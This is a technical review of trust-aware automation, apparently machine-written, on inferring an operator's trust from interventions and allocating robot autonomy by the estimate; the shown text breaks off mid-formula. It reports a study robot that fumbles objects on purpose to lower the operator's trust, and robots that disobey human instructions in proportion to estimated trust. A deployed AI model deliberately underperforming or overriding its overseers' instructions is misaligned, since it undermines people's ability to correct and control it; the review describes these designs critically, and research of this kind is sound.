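# Inferring Operator Trust from Reliance and Allocating Control by It: The Circularity Problem

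## What does it mean to infer trust from reliance?

Trust-aware automation estimates how much its operator trusts it and adjusts its own behaviour to the estimate. The operator is the person who supervises the machine and can take over from it. Many such systems infer trust from what the operator does, chiefly from whether he or she lets the machine act or stops it, without asking the operator anything. They then use the estimate to set how much of the task the machine takes on. Engineers have tried this method on driver assistance, reconnaissance missions and supervised robots. Its weakness is circularity, because the operator's behaviour is both the evidence for trust and what trust is supposed to explain. Once the machine has adjusted itself, the estimate has also helped cause that behaviour.

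Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, tested the method on a simulated robot that picks objects from grocery shelves and drops them into a bin. The operator watches through live video feeds and can steer the arm with a joystick. The robot safely collects 97% of objects that stand in the open, but its success rate falls to 75% for those behind an obstacle. Before each object, the robot decides whether to attempt the pickup itself or ask the operator to steer the arm. If it decides to attempt the pickup, the operator can stop it before it starts and steer the arm instead.

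The robot keeps an estimate of the probability that the operator's trust is high, starting at 0.82. It never asks for help with easy objects, and it attempts hard ones alone only while the estimate is above about 0.73. Suppose the operator stops it once, at a hard object. Under the probabilities that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted to their participants' behaviour, the estimate falls to about 0.57, so the robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each request raises the estimate slightly. If nothing goes wrong on the easy shelves in the meantime, the robot asks for help four times before it attempts a hard object alone again.

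### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Mangalindan and colleagues call the quantity that the robot tracks "human trust". Like much of the field, they start from the definition in Lee and See's 2004 review. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to the outcome. Other people cannot see an operator's attitude directly, but they can see reliance, which is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its advice.

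Researchers sometimes divide reliance into reliance in a narrow sense and compliance. An operator who does nothing because the machine reports no problem is relying on it in the narrow sense, while one who acts because an alarm has gone off is complying with it. Lee and See credit the distinction to Meyer, who in 2001 separated machines that signal when all is well from machines that sound an alarm when something is wrong, and found people more cautious about the alarms. Reliance in the broad sense includes both, and some of the literature calls it dependence. The opposite is intervention, in which the operator stops the machine, overrides it or takes over from it. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists "task intervention" among the objective ways to measure trust, and the shelf robot depends on that measure.

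Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, and other factors also have an influence at each step. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of turning on the machine, and self-confidence (the operator's expectation of doing the task well without the machine) all help shape the intention. A lack of time can then keep the operator from acting on it. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, but fly by hand because there is too little time to engage it.

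Causes of reliance other than trust add noise when we predict behaviour from a known level of trust, but they matter more when we infer trust from behaviour, because they are rival explanations for it. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misplaced trust. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A count of interventions would have shown a full day of reliance whether the crew trusted the system or were busy elsewhere.

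Some behaviours are also better evidence of trust than others. The model fitted to the shelf experiment estimates that operators with high trust let the robot attempt easy objects every time, while operators with low trust did so 97% of the time. An observer therefore learns almost nothing about trust when an operator leaves the robot alone at an easy shelf. At a hard shelf the estimates are 94% and 43%, so an interruption there does provide some evidence about trust.

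### Why designers want a running estimate

Instead of inferring trust from reliance, researchers can ask operators to rate their trust on a questionnaire, and psychologists have validated several scales for this self-reported trust. But asking interrupts the task. Mangalindan and colleagues asked their participants "To what extent did you trust the automation in this scenario?", on a scale from 0 to 10, only when the robot had cleared a shelf, because they judge frequent surveys during the task impractical. A rating at the end of a block can also miss changes in trust within it. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) treats questionnaires as possibly insensitive to moment-to-moment changes, so it interprets them alongside behaviour. Physiological signals such as brain activity can be measured continuously, but few warehouse supervisors will wear an electrode cap at work.

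Interventions take no extra effort to collect, because the operator produces them by doing the job and the machine already logs them. They also arrive in time to influence the machine's next move. A robot needs that timing to choose, before each object, whether to proceed.

Designers treat trust as a latent variable, a quantity in a model that an algorithm infers because nobody can observe it directly. The algorithm is called a trust estimator, and the probability it currently assigns to trust being high is called its belief. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, also treat trust as latent and note that reliance is the usual stand-in for it, but they warn that without careful thought a measure of reliance "may just measure reliance". In their experiment, they put three statements to participants after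 each of 63 search trials lasting 20 seconds, which is possible in a laboratory but mostly not in a workplace.

### The loop

Trust-aware systems use the trust estimate to allocate control, that is, to decide whether the person or the machine acts at a given moment, or how much autonomy the machine has. A wrong estimate can therefore do more harm than it would if it were only logged. The shelf robot goes through the following loop once for every object.

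1. **Behaviour.** The operator lets the robot attempt the object, or stops it.
2. **Estimate.** The estimator revises its belief that trust is high.
3. **Autonomy.** The robot compares the belief with its threshold and, at a hard object, either goes ahead or hands over the joystick.
4. **New behaviour.** The operator responds to the situation that this choice has created, and the response becomes the next input.

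Two design choices in the shelf robot show how much the second step can matter. Mangalindan and colleagues code every interruption as a "faulty" experience, just like a dropped object, because the operator presumably expected a failure. Yet the robot succeeds at three hard objects in four, so most of the interrupted attempts would probably have gone well. They code a request for help with a hard object as a "reliable" experience, which is why the belief rises again during the four requests. But the operator always takes the joystick when asked, whatever his or her trust, so the belief recovers during a period when behaviour could not have distinguished high trust from low. The rate of recovery comes from a fitted probability of 0.13 that a request turns low trust into high, with a reported uncertainty of 0.17.

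Distrust and disuse can reinforce each other even without an estimator. Lee and See point out that operators seldom use a machine they distrust, and that they learn little that could change their minds while it is idle. An estimator adds a second way into this loop, because the machine can now withdraw after a single interruption without any further decision by the operator.

### Definitional and feedback circularity

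The word "circular" covers two separate faults here. One is definitional circularity, which arises when researchers define or check trust only by the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For example, they might say that an operator stopped the robot because trust was low, when their only evidence of low trust is that the operator stopped the robot.

In a simple example, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of a machine's predictions. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares this with a study by Cheng and colleagues, who measured trust in an admissions algorithm with a survey scale. Lai and Tan found that explanations raised trust, while Cheng and colleagues found no effect. These results concern different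 questions and do not contradict each other, because the first study measured actions and the second measured attitudes. Lai and Tan reported their percentage as an outcome and did not use it to change what the machine did next, so there was no feedback.

Latent-variable models can have the same fault, though the mathematics makes it harder to see. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted theirs with an algorithm that looks for the two hidden states that best account for when operators intervened, and for how those states change after successes, failures and requests. Nothing in that procedure identifies the states as trust. They could equally be two levels of alertness, or of patience with the joystick. Mangalindan and colleagues say that most work of this kind applies the label "trust" without directly justifying it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a similar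 but broader complaint about their discipline. They argued that constructs such as complacency, their main example, replace one label with another and are hard to prove wrong. A latent variable does have content of its own if it also predicts something the modellers left out of the fitting, which is why Mangalindan and colleagues went on to compare their hidden state with survey answers.

In feedback circularity, the trust estimate sets the conditions under which the operator next behaves, so later behaviour is no longer an independent check on the estimate. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a system that has this problem but largely avoids the definitional one. Their robot and a person clear a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. To build the model, they showed 222 people videos of a robot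 that did not adapt to anyone. The viewers chose at each object whether to intervene and then rated their trust on a four-question scale. Because of these ratings, trust in the model has a meaning apart from interventions.

Once the robot began to use the model, it picked up the bottles first and left the wine glass until its estimate of trust was high enough. A dropped bottle carries no penalty in the task's scoring, so even a suspicious person has little reason to step in, as Chen and colleagues expected. The robot therefore starts with the objects least likely to reveal distrust. In a version where the robot was likely to drop the glass, it sometimes fumbled a bottle on purpose to lower the trust of people who trusted it too much. That may be good teamwork, but it also means the robot partly caused the operator's later caution.

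The shelf robot faces both risks. Comparing its belief about trust with survey answers reduces the definitional risk, but the answers come from a first experiment in which the robot asked for help at random, with a probability of 0.33 at hard objects. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the belief stays accurate once it determines when the robot asks for help.

### What would count as success

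A claim that a trust-aware system "works" can mean that it measures trust, predicts interventions, or allocates control well. Mangalindan and colleagues report evidence on all three, but of different kinds.

The estimate measures trust only if it agrees with some indicator of trust other than the behaviour it was inferred from, in practice usually self-report. In the shelf experiment, the estimate rose with the ratings, but nobody gave a rating below 3 out of 10, so the low end is untested.

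A test of prediction checks only whether the estimate forecasts when the operator will step in. The large gap between 94% and 43% at hard objects describes the 33 operators whose data went into the fit, and forecasting for other operators would be a harder test. An estimate could also pass that test without measuring trust. If tired operators interrupt more, a variable that tracks tiredness will predict interruptions.

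Allocation is judged by results, and the shelf robot's median score was 84 when it used its belief about the operator's trust and 69 when it ignored it. This depends little on the hidden state being trust, because any other hidden quantity that predicted interruptions as well would have given the robot the same threshold for attempting a hard object. The team earns 3 points when the robot collects an object alone, loses 4 when it fails, earns 1 when the robot asks for help, and gets nothing for an interruption. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object succeeds 75% of the time, so it averages 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, against 1 for asking. Attempting is therefore better only if the operator leaves the robot alone at least 80% of the time. Operators do so 94% of the time under high trust and 43% under low, so the robot's threshold is a probability of high trust of about 0.73. Mangalindan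 and colleagues describe the requests for help as a way of building trust, but maximizing the expected score on the next object gives the same threshold.

Measuring trust accurately would not settle how to allocate control either, because people can trust a machine that performs badly. Chen and colleagues found that maximizing trust does not always give the best team performance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and argues that trust measurements do not reveal whether people do this. Judged only by the number of interventions, an operator who never touches the joystick while the robot drops one hard object in four would look ideal.

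The score also needs scrutiny, because the team earns a point when the operator collects an object by joystick after a request, but none when the operator collects the same object the same way after an interruption.

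## How do online estimators compute trust?

An online trust estimator revises its belief after each event in the task, and most estimators have three parts. A change rule describes how events move trust, for example how far it falls when the robot drops something. A behaviour rule gives the probability that an operator with a given level of trust will step in. The update combines both rules with what the machine has just observed. In its general form it looks like this:

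new belief in θ′ ∝ Σ (over θ) P(θ′ | θ, e) × P(a | θ, x) × old belief in θ

Here θ is the level of trust before the event, θ′ is the level after it, a is the operator's act, x is the situation (such as a hard shelf) and e is the outcome. The behaviour term, P(a | θ, x), gives more weight to trust levels that make the act more likely. The change term, P(θ′ | θ, e), then shifts the estimate to account for the outcome. The ∝ sign means the estimator rescales the results to add up to one.

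Several published estimators leave out the behaviour term. Their estimates depend on what the robot does, and the operator's actions either have no effect or are included in some other way.

### Rules for how trust changes

The simplest change rule counts successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Each robot success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds another fixed amount, larger for most people, to β. The trust estimate is the distribution's mean, α / (α + β).

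Suppose α is 100 and β is 50, so that estimated trust is 0.67. With gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration, one success raises the estimate to 0.71 and one failure lowers it to 0.50. Later in the job, with α at 1,000 and β at 500, the same failure lowers it only to 0.65. The rule reproduces two findings from earlier experiments, that failures change trust more than successes do and that trust becomes more stable with experience. In the long run, these gains bring estimated trust to about 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and about 0.48 for one that succeeds 70% of the time.

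This rule does not use the operator's behavior. The operator's only input is trust ratings, given after every trial in a training session and occasionally afterwards, which the algorithm uses to fit that person's starting values and gains. Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. With ten training trials and a rating after every tenth trial from then on, the typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.059 with ratings every second trial and 0.085 with ratings every 25th. Four participants reported almost no trust throughout, which the model could detect only from their ratings.

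Guo and Yang update their count once per task. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, apply the same idea to every movement within a task. A person first guides a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a tile past an obstacle. From these demonstrations, an algorithm learns a function that scores each movement between −1 and 1. Movements that score above a certain threshold add to α, the others add to β, and older evidence gradually counts for less. In one run of 20 steps, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% by the tenth step and then rose to about 21%.

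The participant rated his trust only at the end of that run, so his ratings can't show whether it actually dipped in the middle. He was the only participant, a 25-year-old with experience of working with robots. Over five test runs, the step-by-step version was slightly further from his ratings than a once-per-task count in the first two, but closer in the last three, where he reported high distrust.

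An older design reads the operator's behaviour as well. Xu and Dudek published OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, which means a chain of linked probabilities that repeats at every time step, and trust is its hidden variable. According to Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, it takes four inputs:

- whether the robot succeeded, coded 0 or 1
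- whether the operator intervened, coded 0 or 1
- whether the operator reports that trust has gone down, stayed the same or gone up
- the operator's rating of trust on a scale from 0 to 1

*TIP* (2023), which covers teams of several people and several robots, likewise describes OPTIMo as estimating trust from the automation's performance and from human behaviour. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) nevertheless calls it a "performance-centric model", and extends it with a time-series model by Lee and Moray that also accounts for faults by the person and the robot together. Guo and Yang point out that OPTIMo updates trust by a linear rule. Its predictions can therefore fall outside the trust scale and have to be truncated.

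Chen and colleagues kept the idea of trust as a single hidden number but put it on a scale from 1 to 7. Their table-clearing robot uses this rule:

θ′ ~ Normal(kₑ θ + cₑ, σₑ)

New trust is a linear function of old trust plus random variation. The slope kₑ, the intercept cₑ and the spread σₑ depend on the kind of object and on the outcome e, which is either that the robot succeeded with the object, that it failed, or that the person intervened. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues collected, trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell more when it had been higher. After interventions it stayed level or fell slightly.

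Mangalindan and colleagues model trust as either high or low, as most designers of this type of model do, because finer scales require more data and computation. The model specifies how likely trust is to change after each type of experience. When the robot successfully picks an easy object, trust stays the same. When it drops an easy object, high trust becomes low with probability 0.71. At a hard shelf, a success turns low trust high with probability 0.64, and a faulty experience turns high trust low with probability 0.33.

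Dropping an easy object plausibly damages trust more than dropping a hard one, but the figure of 0.71 is very uncertain because the robot drops only 3% of easy objects, so the experiment produced few such failures. Mangalindan and colleagues report large uncertainties for the parameters that involve failures and requests for help, up to ±0.56 on a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1.

### Rules that link trust to behaviour

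Chen and colleagues derive the operator's choice from what is at stake. Their rule has two steps. First, trust determines how likely the person thinks it is that the robot will succeed with a particular object:

b = S(γθ + η)

S is the sigmoid function, S(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The numbers γ and η differ from object to object, so the same level of trust can go with confidence about a bottle and doubt about a wine glass. The probability that the person stays put and lets the robot act is then

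P = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Intervening earns no points in this task, so the sum in the brackets is the expected gain from leaving the robot alone. For the wine glass, a success earns 3 points and a failure loses 9. A person who thinks the robot has a 75% chance of success expects to gain nothing and leaves it alone half the time. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 3 points, and the person leaves it alone only 5% of the time. A person who is certain the robot will succeed still leaves it alone only 95% of the time, because the rule always gives intervening some probability.

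For a bottle, a success earns 1 point and a failure loses none, so the probability of staying put ranges only from 50%, for someone certain that the robot will fail, to 73%, for someone certain that it will succeed. The first person is about twice as likely as the second to intervene on a bottle, but about 21 times as likely to intervene on the wine glass. An intervention on the wine glass is therefore much stronger evidence of low trust, and an estimator that counted all interventions alike would lose this information.

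Chen and colleagues tested whether trust improves the prediction of these choices by comparing their rule with one that omits trust and fixes the perceived chance of success for each object. The rule with trust fitted the choices better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (values closer to zero are better), which they take as support for modelling trust. But the gain is small for a rule with at least three more adjustable parameters. On the standard test for comparing such models, a gain of this size would turn up roughly one time in ten even if trust were irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also note that their participants differed considerably.

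The model for the shelf robot is an input-output hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step in response to events and makes some visible acts more likely than others. Its behaviour rule contains only the fitted probabilities that operators leave the robot alone, with no rewards. The model therefore does not distinguish a cautious operator who intervenes because four points are at stake from a distrustful one who intervenes because the robot seems clumsy.

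Some operators are too far away to take over a joystick. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, infer trust from the messages that pass between a person and two robots in a simulated search and rescue mission. The person can ask a robot what it is doing or tell it to go to a particular building. The model predicts how often each kind of message will pass between each pair:

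rate = base rate × exp(c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …)

Each s is a feature of the situation, such as how often the same message has been sent in the same direction before, how often the other party has written, whether the sender is human, or how much the sender trusts the receiver. Each c determines how strongly its feature raises or lowers the rate. To find these coefficients, Li and Zhang had every participant play practice games with one robot that mostly followed its own judgement and one that mostly obeyed. The participants then rated their trust in each robot on a ten-point scale.

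In the real game the coefficients stay fixed, and the estimator infers the level of trust that best explains recent messages. If during practice a participant sent fewer queries to the robot he or she trusted, a burst of queries will lower the estimate. The calculation uses the operator's behavior but not the robots' success or failure, which is the reverse of the Beta models.

All these rules allow for an operator who acts in ways that his or her trust level would not predict. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's planning model, by contrast, the level of trust completely determines how often a supervisor monitors the robot and when he or she stops it, with low trust bringing more monitoring and earlier stops. This assumption is much stronger than Lee and See's claim that trust only guides reliance. Zahedi and Sreedharan have less need to defend it, because their robot learns the supervisor's trust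 by asking or being told, not by inferring it from behaviour.

### What each estimator reads

| Estimator | Reads during the task | How the operator's act enters | Data behind the fit | What the estimate controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo | Robot success or failure, interventions, reported trust | As a separate input beside robot performance | Each operator individually | Nothing in the original model |
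| Chen and colleagues | Successes, failures and interventions, object by object | Twice: as evidence of trust and as an event that changes it | Choices and trust ratings of 222 people | The order in which the robot clears objects |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Difficulty of the shelf, the robot's action, the outcome | As a faulty experience with the robot | Actions of 33 operators, without ratings | Whether the robot attempts a hard object or asks for help |
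| Guo and Yang | Robot success or failure, occasional ratings | Not at all | Trust ratings of 39 people | Nothing |
| Dagdanov and colleagues | A score for each robot movement | Not at all during the task | One person's demonstrations and ratings | Nothing yet |
| Li and Zhang | Time-stamped messages between person and robots | As evidence of trust | Each participant's practice messages and ratings | How readily a robot overrules an instruction |

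Definitional circularity affects these systems to different degrees. With a Beta model, low trust cannot be inferred from an intervention and then used to explain it, because the model does not take interventions as input. But it only predicts how much an operator with a given history would probably trust the robot. If an operator loses trust for a reason outside the robot's record, such as a warning from a colleague, the model will miss the change until the operator's next rating.

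Guo and Yang compared three models that estimated trust from the robot's performance alone. Their Beta model had an average error of 0.072, against 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, which they had modified to leave out the operator's interventions to match the other two. The result favours their way of estimating trust from performance, but it does not show whether including interventions would have improved the estimates.

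In Chen and colleagues' model, a person's intervention affects the trust estimate in two ways. It makes low trust more plausible, and more so when the object is a wine glass than when it is a bottle. It also replaces the robot's attempt, so the person never finds out whether the robot would have succeeded, and trust stays level or falls slightly. The two effects need to be kept separate because an intervention can be a sign of low trust without having lowered it.

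Mangalindan and colleagues' fitting algorithm for the shelf robot treats each interruption both as evidence about the hidden state and as a faulty experience. In the experiment behind the fit, operators interrupted about 18% of the robot's attempts at hard objects. The robot fails at a quarter of the attempts that go ahead, or about 20% of all attempts at these objects. Nearly half of the "faulty" experiences with hard objects must therefore have been interruptions, in which the robot had not dropped anything.

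The 0.33 probability that a faulty experience at a hard shelf turns high trust low is thus an average over two events, a drop and an interruption, though Mangalindan and colleagues present it as the effect of the robot's failure. A drop could well be more likely than that to lower trust and an interruption less likely, but the coding does not distinguish them.

### One interruption, calculated two ways

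A single update shows the difference between these roles. The shelf robot initially assigns a probability of 0.82 to high trust. It tries to pick a hard object, and the operator interrupts. The model gives this interruption a probability of 0.06 if trust is high and 0.57 if it is low.

The estimator uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after the operator interrupts. The probability that trust is high and the operator interrupts is 0.82 × 0.06 = 0.049. The probability that trust is low and the operator interrupts is 0.18 × 0.57 = 0.103. The updated probability that trust is high is therefore 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.103), or about 0.32.

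Mangalindan and colleagues' printed formula for the running belief is different:

new belief = P(high stays high) × old belief + P(low becomes high) × (1 − old belief)

For a faulty experience at a hard shelf, the change rule gives high trust a 0.67 probability of staying high and low trust a 0.12 probability of becoming high. The new belief is 0.67 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.18, or about 0.57. The formula has no behaviour term, so it does not use the behaviour figures of 0.06 and 0.57.

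As a result, the printed formula lowers the belief to 0.57 whether the operator interrupts the robot or leaves it alone and it drops the object, because both count as faulty experiences at a hard shelf. Yet an operator with high trust is likely to leave the robot alone. An update with both terms would give a belief of about 0.30 after the interruption and about 0.62 after the drop.

The two methods differ more at an easy shelf. The fitted model gives operators with high trust a probability of 1 of leaving the robot alone there, so after a single interruption Bayes' rule would cut the belief that trust is high to zero, while the printed formula cuts it to about 0.24. Neither figure is very reliable. The published 1 may be rounded, and a more careful designer would keep such probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that no single action could make the estimate certain.

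Neither calculation includes the operator's reason for interrupting. The operator may have seen the gripper heading for an obstacle, or may have found the joystick quicker. Bayes' rule can take reasons into account only if the behaviour rule includes them, for instance as a third hidden state or a measured feature of the situation. The printed formula could do so only with different coding.

### Rules for allocating control

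The shelf robot chooses its action by comparing its belief with a threshold of about 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues computed this rule by treating the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when part of the state, here trust, is hidden. The computation finds the action with the best long-run score for each belief and kind of shelf. The outcome of the last attempt affects the choice only by changing the belief.

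With a threshold, small differences in belief affect the robot's behaviour only near the threshold. The robot behaves the same at a belief of 0.74 as at 0.99, but at 0.72 it hands over the joystick. The estimates after the interruption (0.30, 0.32 and 0.57) are all below the threshold, so the robot would ask for help at the next hard object whichever formula it used. But a lower belief takes longer to recover, so the choice of formula affects how many requests follow.

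Li and Zhang instead make autonomy proportional to trust. They define a robot's autonomy as the probability that it disobeys an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning. If trust and autonomy share a scale and estimated trust is 0.7, the robot disobeys seven in ten such instructions. This can be useful in their scenario, where only the robots can sense a gas leak that may cause an explosion, and the person may be busy helping the injured elsewhere. For more dangerous missions, Li and Zhang suggest replacing average trust with a cautious figure that accounts for the estimator's uncertainty.

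Under this rule, trust allows the robot to disobey. Two of the 16 participants said that people should still be able to override the robots manually or stop using them. The shelf robot's operator, by contrast, can interrupt any attempt, whatever the belief is.

Li and Zhang add a second rule to proportionality because, they argue, a robot that merely matches low trust will invite micromanagement and waste its abilities. At the start of a mission and after a sudden loss of trust, the robots try to raise trust, for example by explaining a decision and asking for confirmation before going against a command, by apologizing, or by stating how certain they are. The trust estimate then controls what the robots tell the operator as well as how much they decide for themselves.

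Chen and colleagues' robot never hands over control. Its allocation rule is the order in which it takes on tasks, and the person may step in at any point. The robot, too, plans with a POMDP, which lets it weigh the points an action earns now against what the action will reveal about the person's trust and how it will change that trust.

Moving the bottles first suits a robot that always succeeds. When the robot has a 90% chance of dropping the glass, the team needs the person to intervene, so the robot goes for the glass first, while trust is low and the person is most likely to stop it. Chen and colleagues cut the reward for moving bottles in the version where the robot fumbles them on purpose. That robot starts with the can of fish as a test and drops bottles only if the person lets it take the can, which it treats as a sign of high trust.

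Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner makes a similar trade-off in how the robot does each task. The robot can follow the plan its supervisor expects, which is usually less efficient, or the most efficient plan, which may look strange, or something in between. It can also put effort into explanations. When trust is low, the robot does better to follow the expected plan, because a surprising one is likely to make the supervisor intervene. When trust is high, the supervisor checks less often, so the robot can save effort with the more efficient plan.

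## What else makes an operator intervene?

An operator who is deciding whether to stop a machine compares two prospects, and trust in the machine bears directly on only one of them. Suppose a success is worth s and a failure is worth f, whoever does the task. The operator thinks the machine will succeed with probability p and that he or she would succeed with probability q. Stepping in also has a cost, c, which covers the effort and the time it takes from other work. The two prospects are worth:

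leave the machine alone: p × s + (1 − p) × f

intervene: q × s + (1 − q) × f − c

The operator intervenes when the second is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

(q − p)(s − f) > c

Here p is the closest counterpart to trust and q is self-confidence. An observer who sees one act learns only whether the left side was larger than the right, and can infer little about p alone from that.

Suppose success on a task is worth 12 points more than failure, and intervening carries a 1.2-point penalty. The operator should then intervene whenever q exceeds p by more than 0.1. One operator thinks the robot succeeds 85% of the time and that she would succeed 97% of the time. Before the penalty, her expected gain from intervening is 0.12 × 12 = 1.44 points, so she stops the robot. A second operator gives the robot a 60% chance of success and himself 65%. His expected gain before the penalty is only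 0.6 points, so he lets the robot continue. An estimator that uses only whether each operator intervened ranks the second as more trusting, although he expects the robot to fail 40% of the time.

If the observer knows nothing about q, an intervention in this task shows only that p is below 0.9. Leaving the robot alone shows nothing about p, because the operator may rate their own chances even lower.

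Watching for longer does not solve the problem, because operators with different confidence in the robot can make the same choices on every object. Suppose the observer sees the first operator handle many objects of different value. She starts to intervene once the difference in points between success and failure exceeds c / (q − p), which is 10 for her. An operator who gives the robot a 40% chance of success and herself 52% also starts at 10 points, and so does one with a smaller gap in confidence and a joystick closer to hand.

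The inequality also shows when trust could be inferred from behaviour. If q, the stakes and the cost all stayed the same, an operator who began to intervene more would have to trust the machine less. An estimator could then track changes in trust even if it got the level wrong. How well this works in practice depends on how much the other terms change during ordinary use.

### Stakes

The table-clearing robot built by Chen and colleagues shows the effect of stakes most clearly, because its designers specified them in points. A person who wants the most points should stop the robot from moving the wine glass if its chance of success seems lower than 0.75. For the can of fish, which earns 2 points or loses 4, the threshold is 0.67. For a bottle it is zero, so stopping the robot never gains points.

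Someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with every object would stop it at the glass and leave it alone at the can. An estimator that ignored the stakes would infer that trust had risen between the glass and the can. People in the experiments behaved much as expected from the points. They let the robot take the bottles even when their trust was low, and stopped it at the glass unless their trust was higher.

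Chen and colleagues' estimator includes the stakes and so avoids that mistake, but it sets the other two terms by assumption. It gives every intervention a reward of zero, which amounts to assuming that people never drop anything (q = 1) and that stepping in loses them 3 points for the glass, 2 for the can and 1 for a bottle. This suited the online experiment, where participants who chose to intervene only watched a video of the object being moved. In a real kitchen, someone might leave the glass to the robot because their own hands shake, and the estimator would count that as trust.

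In the grocery-shelf experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, letting the robot continue earned more points on average than interrupting it whenever its chance of success was above 57%. The robot succeeded with hard objects 75% of the time, so an operator who knew this and cared only about points would never have interrupted. Yet operators stopped about 18% of those attempts. Some may have underestimated the robot. Others may have cared more about avoiding a dropped object than the four-point penalty implies.

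### Self-confidence and the difficulty of the task

Lee and Moray's 1994 paper on trust and self-confidence is a standard reference for the role of q. As Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) summarize it in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, people are more likely to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments to retest this idea and test whether harder tasks make people use automation more. In all three, participants chose whether to switch on an aid that only gave advice, which is related to overriding a robot but not the same decision.

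In the first experiment, 150 students dispatched trucks when they were full while also matching package codes. An aid flashed the word "DISPATCH" when a truck was full and was right 86% of the time. Patton made the matching task easy or hard by choosing codes with dissimilar or similar letters. The hard version lowered matching accuracy from 93% to 81% and truck accuracy from 63% to 57%, but participants were about as likely to switch the aid on in both versions. Their self-confidence, which the inequality uses instead of task difficulty, also hardly changed, at 6.55 and 6.33 out of 10.

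Participants who never switched on the aid trusted it less than the others did. But those who used it once trusted it as much as those who used it both times, and only self-confidence distinguished these two groups. The order of the blocks also changed reliance without showing up in either rating. People who had first done the task by hand chose the aid more often than people who had started with the aid, although the gap between self-confidence and trust was the same in both groups. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the aid's benefit easier to notice.

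The second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was following them. They could switch on an aid that highlighted suspects, and did so in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20. The aid highlighted the right ship 89% of the time with 5 ships but 62% of the time with 20. People therefore used it more where it deserved less trust, presumably because their own chances of finding the ship had fallen too. The increase was modest and appeared only when Patton compared the two extremes. Use did not differ significantly across all four levels.

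The pattern was clearer over a wider range of difficulty. In the third experiment, 86 people did the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships. One group made its choices with 2 ships and then with 15. Its use of the aid rose from 45% to at least 70%, but its average trust barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.21. Self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43 on the same scale. An estimator that inferred trust from use of the aid would have shown a large rise in trust that the participants did not report.

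Patton then entered the causes together in a regression. Trust was a significant predictor of use of the aid until Patton added the number of ships to the model. Self-confidence and the number of ships both remained significant, so difficulty seems to affect use of the aid not only by making people doubt themselves.

These results are limited evidence for q. Participants rated their self-confidence after choosing whether to use the aid, and having just relied on it may have lowered the rating. Self-confidence and the difference between trust and self-confidence each accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in use, so adding either to an estimator would leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Patton also cites a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which trust, but not self-confidence, affected how far people followed an aid that was always present. Patton's explanation is that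 switching an aid on and following its advice are different decisions. Stopping a working robot is somewhere between the two, so it is hard to say how strongly self-confidence affects a supervisor's interventions.

### A second task

Supervisors usually have other work to do, so Mangalindan and Srivastava had 11 college students do a second task while deciding whether to interrupt the shelf robot. The students had to keep a mouse pointer inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. Each student supervised 60 pickups, half of them hard, and rated their trust in the robot after each one.

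The probability that a student left the robot alone at a hard object came out as

P = S(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

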